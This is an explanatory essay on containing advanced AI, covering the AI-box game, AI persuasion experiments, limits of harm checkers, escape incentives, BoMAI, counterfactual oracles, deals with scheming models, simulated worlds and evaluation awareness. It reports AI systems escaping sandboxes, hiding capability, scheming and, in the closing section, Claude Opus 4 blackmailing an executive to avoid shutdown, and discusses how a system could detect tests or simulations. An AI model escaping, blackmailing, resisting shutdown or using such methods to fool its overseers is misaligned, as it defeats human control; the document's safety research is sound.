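Most people who use a contained system will want more than a few bits from it, so they will have to read what it writes. Vinge thought that a system much cleverer than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, tried to show that even a human could talk their way out.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays a contained AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep reading and replying, but may resist in any way, including by ignoring a good argument, stepping out of character or repeating "no". The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but can offer almost anything within the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both treat it as real.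 The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not count.

Yudkowsky played the AI against people who had said they would not let it out. He won the first two games, both in 2002. He later played three more for stakes of thousands of dollars, won one and lost two, and then stopped. Others have since played under similar rules, including a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who reported a loss and then two wins in 2013.

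Only the players know how Yudkowsky won the first two games, because the rules forbid revealing more than the result unless both players agree. One argument for the secrecy is that a reader who saw the winning message might decide it would never have worked on them, and conclude that they were safe from every other message. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking what happened. The gatekeeper might have heard a brilliant argument, grown tired, or decided that a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously.

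Five games are too few to establish a success rate. Even with a fair sample of players, three wins in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. This sample wasn't fair, since the gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the question and the AI player was unusually motivated. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing would really escape, which made it much easier to say yes than it would be in a real machine room. On the other hand, the games may understate a real system's chances, because the AI player had only human abilities and a real system might have months instead of hours.

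The games do show that some people who expected to refuse changed their minds after reading text for a couple of hours. This is a reason not to rely on an operator's confidence that they would refuse. The games provide little evidence about a trained operator who has a colleague to consult and no power to open the door.

### Measuring how well AI persuades

Controlled experiments now offer better evidence than role-play, though they address a different question. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model trying to persuade them or to a comparison group, so a difference between the groups' later ratings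 could be attributed to the conversation.

The models changed people's minds. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by about 16 points on average. Extra training in persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual made much less difference. Giving people a great deal of information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

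That last finding matters for containment because the system in the machine room is there to write dense technical reports. The chemist can't check every claim in a report on a new catalyst, and the study suggests that a large number of confident claims is persuasive even when many are wrong. A narrow channel would remove most of this influence, because a system that can only pick one of four metals can't add supporting claims.

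The experiment doesn't measure how often an operator would break a rule. Moving 16 points on a tax policy question is a much smaller step than plugging in a forbidden cable, and the participants weren't told to resist. But a contained system may need to persuade only one of many operators, once. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do if trained to persuade.

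A company can make persuasion less useful even if its operators are no harder to persuade. It can replace the chemist every few days, so that none of them forms a long relationship with the AI, or have two chemists read each report separately. It can also have a program check every answer before anyone acts on it. That is the most attractive option if the answer is a program too long for people to read, but any such checker is limited in what it can do.

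### Why no program can check every other program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) describe that limit in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They prove that no checker can, for every program and every input, finish running and correctly report whether running the program on that input would harm people.

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can always tell which. Suppose a procedure called Halts could always tell. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to check whether P would finish when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if Halts predicts that it will finish, and it finishes if Halts predicts that it will run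 forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Harm would make Halts possible. Take any program T and input i, where running T does no harm by itself, and write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run T on i.
2. If that finishes, do something harmful.

Q harms people if and only if T finishes on input i. Running Harm on Q would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Turing showed that no program can do this for every T and i, so Harm cannot exist either. Greater intelligence or a faster computer would not help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on who writes the checker.

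The paper's title overstates what this proof shows. The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, but people may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe in some defined respect. Similarly, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary operating system is correct, yet programmers wrote seL4 together with a proof of its correctness. They could do this because they chose a program they could prove things about.

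A company can also use a checker that is allowed to return "don't know", and refuse to run any program that the checker does not confirm is harmless. Such a checker could avoid ever approving a harmful program without contradicting the theorem, but it would reject some harmless ones. It might reject nearly all programs as complicated as a modern AI model.

The proof also depends on programs that may run for an unlimited time. If the company asks only whether a program will do harm in its first million steps, it can simulate those steps and check, provided it can also simulate everything the program would receive from outside. This is mathematically valid but a poor way to contain a dangerous system, because simulating the system means running it, and the simulation then needs its own container.

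Barriers don't need a checker like Harm. A locked room with no cables restricts every program inside it in the same way, so nobody has to predict what any of them would do. The theorem applies to the output channel, where someone has to decide which answers to let through. Even there, the lack of an exact definition of harm is a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues assume the checker has such a definition, but nobody can yet write one that would tell a good recipe for a catalyst from one with something wrong at step 31.

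## Incentives: what a contained system gains by leaving or staying

A locked door holds a system whatever it wants, so a company that trusted its barriers completely would not need to know the system's aims. The argument for caring about them anyway has three steps:

1. No barrier that still lets useful answers out is perfect.
2. A capable system with a reason to leave will keep searching for the flaw.
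3. Safety therefore also depends on whether the system has such a reason.

Few people now dispute that barriers are imperfect. OpenAI's models have found ways out of hardened virtual machines, and a physically isolated system can still communicate with people through its terminal.

If each escape attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a system that tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting out. Real attempts aren't independent, because a sandbox with no flaws will hold however many times the system tries, and an alarm may end the search early. But persistence clearly matters. In SandboxEscapeBench, a model that often gave up early scored well below one that never did. The researchers had told both models to escape, so the result doesn't show whether a model would persist unasked.

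Barriers are still useful when a system has no incentive to leave, because it can cross a boundary by accident while working on its task.

### Why many goals supply a reason

A system may want to get out even if nobody gave it that goal. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Suppose the system in the machine room wants only to find a catalyst. It won't find one if the company switches it off, and it will stop looking if the company gives it another goal. It could also search faster if it got out and used a thousand more computers.

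Bostrom's *Superintelligence* developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any final goal.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions: an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals. These cases are too unusual to be very reassuring. A more useful exception is a system that cares only about the next few minutes, since it has little use for power that would only help it later.

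Another objection is that current models may have a jumble of context-dependent habits rather than stable goals, which would make them unlikely to carry out a long plan. But an escape doesn't always need a long plan. The model that Anthropic trained on cheatable tasks tended to break out of its sandbox during single simulated tests.

The broadest objection is that something can be useful without being worth the risk. Money helps with nearly every human goal, yet most people don't rob banks. Omohundro describes what a system could gain by leaving, but whether it would try also depends on its chances of success and on what it already has.

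### When staying is the better choice

Suppose the system values staying at S, getting out at W and being caught at C, and estimates its chance of getting out at p. An attempt is then worth pW + (1 − p)C on average, so the system does at least as well by staying if

S ≥ pW + (1 − p)C.

Suppose a contained system values staying at 60, getting out at 100 and being caught at 0. These values, like the others below, are invented. If an escape attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth 100p on average, so the system stays as long as p is at most 0.6. In general, if staying is worth S, getting out W and being caught C, with W greater than C, the system stays as long as p is at most (S − C) / (W − C).

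| Situation | Staying | Getting out | Being caught | Stays while p is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The company treats the system better | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The company makes being caught worse | 60 | 100 | −50 | 0.73 |
| The company plans to shut the system down soon | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The system has vast ambitions outside | 60 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.06 |

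Barriers lower p, and incentives change the three values. False beliefs change the system's estimates of any of these, so a convincing dummy camera might keep a system inside. The system's decision depends on its own estimates, so an overconfident system may try to leave when it has no real chance, and a system that hasn't noticed an open door may stay.

The formula assumes that every failed attempt gets the system caught. Suppose instead that half of all failures go unnoticed, and that the system then carries on as before, with a value of 60. A failure is now worth 30 on average, and the limit on p falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. If nobody ever noticed a failure, the system would lose nothing by trying, and any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile. An alarm that detects failed attempts therefore gives the system more reason to stay, even if it never stops a successful one.

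Penalizing an AI for being capable can backfire. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable AI then does better by appearing weak, whether or not its aims are good, so hiding its ability is not evidence of bad aims. Halting it can also leave both sides worse off, which a credible promise would avoid.

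The company can use the condition for staying only if it knows roughly what the system values. Several researchers have tried to avoid this requirement by designing a system for which getting out has no value.

### An agent that gains nothing after the door opens

A clever enough agent that maximises its reward would do best to seize control of whatever delivers the reward and neutralise anyone who might interfere. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent with no use for such power, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It is "myopic" because it maximises only the reward from the current episode, a session with a fixed number of steps.

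BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

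Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and after 12 of them BoMAI could persuade the operator to walk out and release a copy of it. If it did, it would lose the rewards for the last eight steps. The copy might go on to take over the world, but the episode's rewards would already be fixed, and BoMAI gives no weight to later ones. It therefore gains nothing by getting out, and would stay even if it were certain the takeover would succeed.

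Cohen and colleagues sketch a design in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure with the operator inside. They think a large company could afford this and that the operator's job would be much safer than coal mining.

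A sealed room is not enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its world works and might learn it wrongly. It considers many models of the world and plans with the one most probable given its experience. One model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models predict every reward correctly. But an agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and arranging for the memory to be altered.

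To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to simulate an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units make a model's starting weight about 1,000 times smaller. Simulating the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so the favoured models should represent the outside world as frozen until the door opens. An agent using such a model would expect to gain nothing from trying to change the outside world.

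They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof has these assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the episode's rewards depend on its effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

No real computer could run BoMAI, because satisfying the first assumption requires it to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. For the assumption about memory, Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from ten simple control tasks, in which successful agents tended to use bigger networks for bigger environments. Those tasks are much simpler than comparing a model of a room with a model of a room and a planet. The guarantee also holds only eventually, though Cohen and colleagues argue informally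 that BoMAI would be safe earlier, because it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Even if all this works, BoMAI may give wrong answers, because it aims to please the operator before the door opens. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of the design, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end its rewards. Cohen and colleagues reply that wrong answers from an agent with no outside ambitions are not catastrophic, so people could find the mistakes and try again. That may be true of a bad research proposal, but finding the mistake later would not help a patient who needed emergency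 treatment.

A more basic problem is that developers do not write goals into current models the way BoMAI's designers wrote the episode's reward into its planning procedure. They train a network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A network trained in short episodes might come to pursue only each episode's reward, or it might come to pursue something outside the room and cooperate because that keeps it running until it gets a chance to leave. The scores would not distinguish these cases. In the online discussion, those defending the paper accepted that any practical approximation of BoMAI would need checking for new problems of this kind.

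*MONA* (2025) describes a practical form of short-sighted training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive later, so it can reinforce an innocent-looking step that sets up a cheat. MONA credits each action only for its immediate reward, which can reflect an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the long run. A step that sets up a cheat then earns no extra credit if the cheat later works. This removes one way training can teach a system to scheme, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting network is short-sighted.

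### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

BoMAI's rewards come from a person it can flatter. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes an oracle that gains nothing by influencing its reader. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle wants to escape and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it.

Suppose the chemist asks what percentage of the raw material a new catalyst will convert. After the oracle answers, a random device hides the answer from everyone with a small probability, say 1 in 100. If the answer is hidden, the laboratory still tests the catalyst, and an automatic system rewards the oracle according to how close its prediction was. In the other 99 cases, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before the chemist reads the answer.

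The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true result, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which penalises large errors. If the oracle assigns equal probability to 60% and 70%, the answer with the highest expected reward is 65%. Manipulating the chemist can't increase the reward, because the reward is 0 whatever she does after reading an answer, and a hidden answer can't influence her. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the oracle's reward.

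The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its prediction, which can differ from what actually happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Predictions that people could read were partly self-fulfilling. A company that would have earned 6, as the oracle predicted, earned 7.8 after people read the prediction. The network's errors fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the public ones. Predicting what would happen if nobody heard is an advantage for some questions. If the oracle warns of an explosion and a chemist prevents it, the warning was very useful even though the explosion never happened.

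The method suits only questions that a machine can score afterwards. To learn whether a treatment works, people would have to test it even when they had not seen the oracle's answer. When an answer is hidden, they also must not put the question to a second oracle, because the first might predict this and describe a world in which people read the second one's answer. And if the device hides 1 answer in 100, the oracle gets feedback on only 1% of its answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

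All of this fails if training has produced an oracle whose goal is not a high score. If its goal were to get out, it would risk very little by making every answer manipulative, because people read 99 of every 100. Hiding more answers would make manipulation riskier but the oracle less useful.

### Acting as if an event could not happen

Companies might also want a system to ignore an opportunity they can't rule out. The same two researchers, in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), describe how to do this without deceiving the system.

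Suppose there is a 1% chance that a power failure will unlock the machine room tonight. Working normally is worth 60 to the system whether or not the power fails. Preparing to exploit a failure is worth 55 if the power stays on and 1,000 if it fails. On average, preparing is worth 0.99 × 55 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 64.45, which is more than 60, so the system prepares.

Suppose the company fixes the system's reward at 50 whenever the power fails, whatever the system has done. Working then has an expected reward of 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 50 = 59.9, and preparing has one of 0.99 × 55 + 0.01 × 50 = 54.95. The system chooses to work, as it would if it believed the power could never fail. The fixed reward adds the same amount to every plan, so only the outcomes with the power on affect its choice.

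Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. The system knows the true odds but has nothing to gain from acting on them. A false belief could produce the same behaviour, but the system might discover that it was false. Effective disbelief avoids this risk because it doesn't rely on deceiving the system.

Effective disbelief works only for events whose probability the system cannot influence. If it could cause or prevent the power failure, a fixed reward of 50 would give it a reason to keep the power on, and a fixed reward of 70 would give it a reason to cut it. The most obvious use, making a system act as if its own escape were impossible, is therefore ruled out because the system's actions affect whether it escapes.

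Other indifference methods deal with events that a system can influence. In one of the paper's examples, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for selling drinks to people who wear them. It soon learns to give everyone a wristband. One solution is to base the later reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity. The robot can't change that by handing out more wristbands.

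Another method compensates a system when people change its goal. The compensation equals the reward it could have expected under the old goal minus the reward it can expect under the new one. Preparing early for the new goal would raise its later rewards but reduce the compensation by the same amount. The system then has no reason to resist the change or to prepare for it. But the compensation is fragile, because a system would lose nothing by deleting it from its own reward.

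People can apply these methods even to a reward too complicated for them to understand. The methods still assume that the system maximises its reward and models the world accurately, and a trained network may do neither. If power failures are rare in training, the network will have little experience of the fixed reward, and it may have learned to pursue a goal that a power failure really would help it achieve.

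### Offering the system something

A company makes offers to a system in case training has already gone wrong. The company tries to find out what the system wants and to make cooperation a better way of getting it.

*Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes in detail a deal with AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control. The developer would promise a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its real aims, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

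An early system with little chance of rebelling successfully has poor alternatives to accepting an offer. If it waits, newer models, probably with different goals, will soon replace it. If successful rebellion is worth 100 to it, failure is worth 0 and the chance of success is 1%, then rebelling is worth 1. An offer worth 10 would be better even if the system thought the company only 20% likely to honor it, because the offer would still be worth 2. A system with a 90% chance of success would turn the same offer down, because rebelling would be worth 90. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* describes this approach as most promising for earlier systems, and predicts that developers of full superintelligence will need a mature science of shaping what AI systems want.

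Some of an AI system's preferences may be so easy to satisfy that developers don't need to bargain over them. For example, training might leave a system caring more about high scores than about good work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers consider satisfying such a preference as long as they have not caught the system behaving dangerously. A system that already has a high score has less reason to cheat to get one. To estimate how much reward is enough, developers could offer the system a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, then raise the guaranteed reward until the system was indifferent. The proposal excludes cases where this would make the system much less useful or more ambitious, and developers would still try first to avoid creating unintended motives.

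There is a little experimental evidence. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money made no more difference than the chance to take its objection to Fish. The result supports giving models a way to object, but it is weak evidence that they respond to payment.

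It is unclear what else a model might want. Transformer reports anecdotes of Claude using freely available computing time to draw fractals. Such time could be offered as payment at little cost, if Claude would change its behaviour for it. Payment could also encourage scheming. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a system might scheme and save the evidence to claim the money.

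Offers work better than the other ideas when training produces unintended goals, because they don't depend on the system having any particular goal. But people still have to find out what the system wants, and it has to be something they can safely provide. The system may also behave as if it had different goals in different contexts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (April 2026) argues that this need not prevent simple deals, as long as the system behaves better when it gets an offer and responds to whether people keep their word.

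### What makes an offer believable

An AI system has good reasons to doubt a company's promise to pay it. It usually can't own property or enforce a contract, so the company could put money into an account and later take it back. The company also can't bind future governments to honour its promises. And if the system admits to bad aims, its developers have a reason to retrain or withdraw it, and it may lose more from that than it gains from the payment.

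Immediate, irreversible payments avoid much of this problem because the system doesn't have to trust anyone for long. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering them before trying to make long-term promises more credible. An independent foundation also helps, because the system then has to rely more on the trustees than on the company. A record of honoured deals helps too.

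The company can also make it safer for the system to consider an offer. It could tell every system to claim good aims during negotiations, whether or not the claim is true, unless the system decides to accept, so that a refusal would reveal nothing about its real aims.

Promises to an AI would be easier to enforce if it had legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of company, the A-corp, through which AI agents could lawfully acquire resources. The danger is that a system might behave well while it built up assets, then turn on people once it was strong enough. To guard against this, the proposal would let legal authorities monitor A-corps, confiscate their assets and dissolve them. But the threat of confiscation would also give the AI less reason to trust that it could keep what it was paid.

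People need to be able to trust the system as well. They can check some evidence of bad aims immediately, for instance by asking the system to demonstrate a hidden ability, but they can't check a promise never to seize control. The system may keep that promise only while an attempt is unlikely to succeed. A company would therefore do better to bargain for evidence and easily checked work than for good intentions.

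The hardest doubt to remove is whether an offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems are very badly placed to judge what is true because people have so much control over them. Tests that use false offers make genuine ones harder to believe. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton therefore propose that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to real situations, including genuine offers, and compensate systems they have deceived in tests.

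## False beliefs about where the system is

A company can leave a system's barriers and incentives alone and instead change what it believes about its situation. Proposals of this kind involve at least four different beliefs, which people often confuse:

| What the system believes | What its operators hope for |
|---|---|
| There is no outside world | It never tries to leave, because it knows of nowhere to go |
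| This may be a test | It behaves well in case someone is judging it |
| I have a chance to escape | It shows whether it would take the chance |
| I have already won | It stops hiding its aims and acts on them |

Some researchers are trying to make AI systems suspect that they are being tested, while others are trying to remove that suspicion. A system that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, which helps containment. But its good behaviour is then poor evidence of what it would do unobserved, and a fake escape route or a false victory will reveal little about it.

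### Worlds with nothing outside them

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing the first human-level AI systems inside virtual worlds. A system raised on abstract mathematics knows very little, but one raised in a virtual world could learn to talk, cooperate, fight and invent without learning that our world exists. The programmers would write the virtual world's laws so that no action inside it could affect anything outside. They would watch how the systems behaved before deciding whether to let them talk to people or control machines.

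Chalmers noted that watching the virtual world lets information out of it, and that a sufficiently intelligent system that knew people were watching could work out how to persuade them to release it. He wanted as little information as possible to get in, so the system would have no conversations with people, no human writing and few quirks in its world that might suggest a designer. He thought these limits could contain early systems for a while, but that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

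Simulating a world in enough detail to contain working brains would take enormous computing power. Running each mind as a separate program, as video games do with their characters, takes less and also makes it harder for the systems to alter their own minds. But a system that examined its simulated head would find nothing there that did its thinking. Chalmers expected such systems to conclude that the mind is separate from the body, which would be true of them. A curious one might then ask where its mind was.

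*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes a programme for testing AI agents in simulated worlds called simboxes, short for simulation sandboxes. The tests would measure how capable an agent design is, and whether agents of that design help others or only themselves. The simplest simbox might be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might look like Minecraft, and eventually like a complete fantasy world. Magic would replace technology there. Mastering it would test an agent's inventiveness, and the most powerful spells could stand in for nuclear weapons.

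The agents would have no words for computers or simulations. Cannell argues that this makes even a very capable design safe to test, because a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might become a philosopher but would more likely become a farmer. Agents would live and die inside the simbox, and little or nothing except a score would leave it for the risky ones.

Cannell worries less about agents breaking out than about agents becoming religious. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a reason to be kind whatever it cares about, so its kindness is poor evidence of its aims. The designers would need to write a culture without divine judgement, or one whose gods judge something unrelated to kindness. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a shorter case for the same idea, drafts a scripture in which a creator explains that he looks in about once every 500 years,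 never interferes and offers no afterlife. The text might appear as a floating mountain, so that the inhabitants could not doubt who wrote it.

Like a system trained on abstract mathematics, an agent trained in a simbox could do little for anyone outside, because its simulated world may not even have our chemistry. Cannell answers that the simbox is for choosing a design. Once a design has passed, developers would train a new agent of the same design on real human knowledge, which would take about one extra training run.

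That works only if good behaviour comes from a system's design and not its training. Cannell proposes a design that is supposed to learn to care about others whatever environment it is trained in, but nobody has shown that it would. Anthropic's experiment with cheatable tasks is discouraging, because training alone made the model far more prone to breaking out of its sandbox.

The shorter proposal would avoid this problem by releasing the same agent that passed the test. But that agent would then discover that its makers had lied to it about the nature of reality and had terminated its less obedient predecessors. The proposal lists revenge as one of seven ways it could fail. As a precaution, it suggests having human-controlled characters treat the agents horribly inside the simbox to test whether they stay loyal. It concedes that this might be very cruel if the agents can suffer.

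Neither version suits today's language models, which have already read about computers, simulations and AI safety tests.

### Making a system doubt that its world is real

Developers can't keep the idea of a simulation from a system that has read the internet, but they might be able to use the idea to contain it. In what Bostrom calls anthropic capture (the term is unrelated to the company Anthropic), a system that suspects it is in a simulation tries to please the simulators. The operators don't have to lie for this to work, as long as the system can't be sure whether it is in a simulation and expects whoever is watching to punish an escape.

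Developers can create this doubt by nesting simulations. They train the system in a small simulated world, then release it into a larger one that it might take for reality, and repeat this several times. When the system reaches the real world and sees a chance to take control, it may hesitate in case this is another simulation.

The more the system values getting out, the more likely it must think it is in a simulation before it will choose to stay. Suppose, again with invented values, that it assigns 60 to staying and 100 to really getting out, and that an attempt outside a simulation would certainly succeed. An attempt inside a simulation would get it shut down, which it values at 0. If it thinks it is in a simulation with probability q, an attempt is worth 100(1 − q) on average, so it stays as long as q is at least 0.4. If it values getting out at 1,000, it stays only if q is at least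 0.94.

After nine simulations, a system might think it equally likely to be in any of the ten worlds, so q would be 0.9. That is enough to hold the system with modest ambitions, but the one with vast ambitions would need 16 simulations. This counting works only if the worlds look alike to the system. If what it sees is 1,000 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a simulation become odds of 9 to 1,000, and q falls below 1%.

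### Why the real world may be hard to mistake

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI researcher, think the evidence would be at least that strong. Their reply, *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, is an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report hearing the nested-simulation plan from senior people at AI companies.

They first argue that reality is very large. Games and training environments are usually much smaller than the AI inside them, while the real world contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. An AI could test for this by requesting calculations that are hard to do but easy to check, such as finding the two prime factors of a very long number. A simulation can return the right answer only if someone does the calculation.

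Some responses would also be too hard to fake. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that makes a stock trade, and a billion more trades follow within a day. Operators could easily generate a billion random trades, but real traders think about what they see and react to each other. Imitating that would take about as much intelligence as all those traders have.

The real world also contains an explanation of where the AI came from, since its physical laws allowed people to evolve, and those people built the computers and trained the AI. The rules of Minecraft could hardly have produced an AI of that scale, so an AI in Minecraft could infer that something existed outside. A game also looks more like something somebody made than the real world does, whose physical laws are simple enough to seem complete on their own.

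A superintelligence might still wonder whether our universe is a simulation run by more powerful beings. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would have no particular reason to think those beings cared about people. The beings might reward it for sparing humanity, but they might equally be annoyed. These remote possibilities roughly cancel out, and the system would still have a definite use for the resources that people control.

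Operators could try to edit the system's mind so that every check it made appeared to give the result they wanted. They would have to keep doing so as the system grew more capable and thought of new checks. If they understood its mind that well, they could probably give it good goals directly instead of deceiving it.

Much of this reply assumes a superintelligence. Only a superhuman trader could run the stock market test, and only a system able to take over would need to weigh humanity's resources against an unlikely punishment. A weaker system could use the size and history of the world as clues only if it could observe them. A model that reads text and runs commands on one computer can't survey the world's computing power, and another language model can write every reply it receives with little compute. Some models have mistaken real websites for simulated ones.

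The argument about indifferent simulators also applies only to beings beyond our universe. A model that suspects its developer is testing it has a good idea of what the developer wants to see.

Anthropic capture therefore looks weakest against the most dangerous systems, because they would be best able to check whether their world was real. It might still help with a system that can do serious damage but has little chance to investigate its surroundings. Current models are closer to that description, and researchers can measure how often they suspect they are being tested and how they respond.

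### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They collected 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which.

AUROC, the usual score for telling tests from real interactions, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on records of agents carrying out tasks. Containment mostly concerns agents, so the higher figure is more worrying.

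*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method. The researchers asked each of 12 models up to five questions about each of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. One question was whether anybody would suffer concrete harm if the AI's answer were subtly wrong. Because a set of questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, the researchers chose the most revealing set for each model.

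Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each of the three companies' models, the newest did best. The scores are hard to compare with those of 2025 because the records and questions were different. Stronger models have appeared since.

These scores may partly reflect differences in writing style. Every model tested rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. In one experiment that used only real conversations, which model wrote the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. The method also involves asking the model directly, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

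Models often raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, but they may still notice.

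Researchers look for suspicions that a model doesn't mention by examining its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activity inside six models. The probe distinguished test prompts from real ones in every model, with a score above 0.7. This alone doesn't show that suspicion affects what a model does, because a model may register the difference without using it.

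*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic scored the automated behaviour tests in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each record, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

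One outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned. The model frequently mentioned that it was being tested, so the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic published the best-known comparison in June 2025. Claude Opus 4 handled a fictional company's email, from which it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it judged the situation real and about 6% of those where it judged it a test.

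The researchers didn't control which runs made the model suspicious, so something else may have influenced both its judgement and its choice. But if suspicion did cause the difference, a model that always recognised the test would look more than eight times safer than one that never did, even if both would behave identically in a real company.

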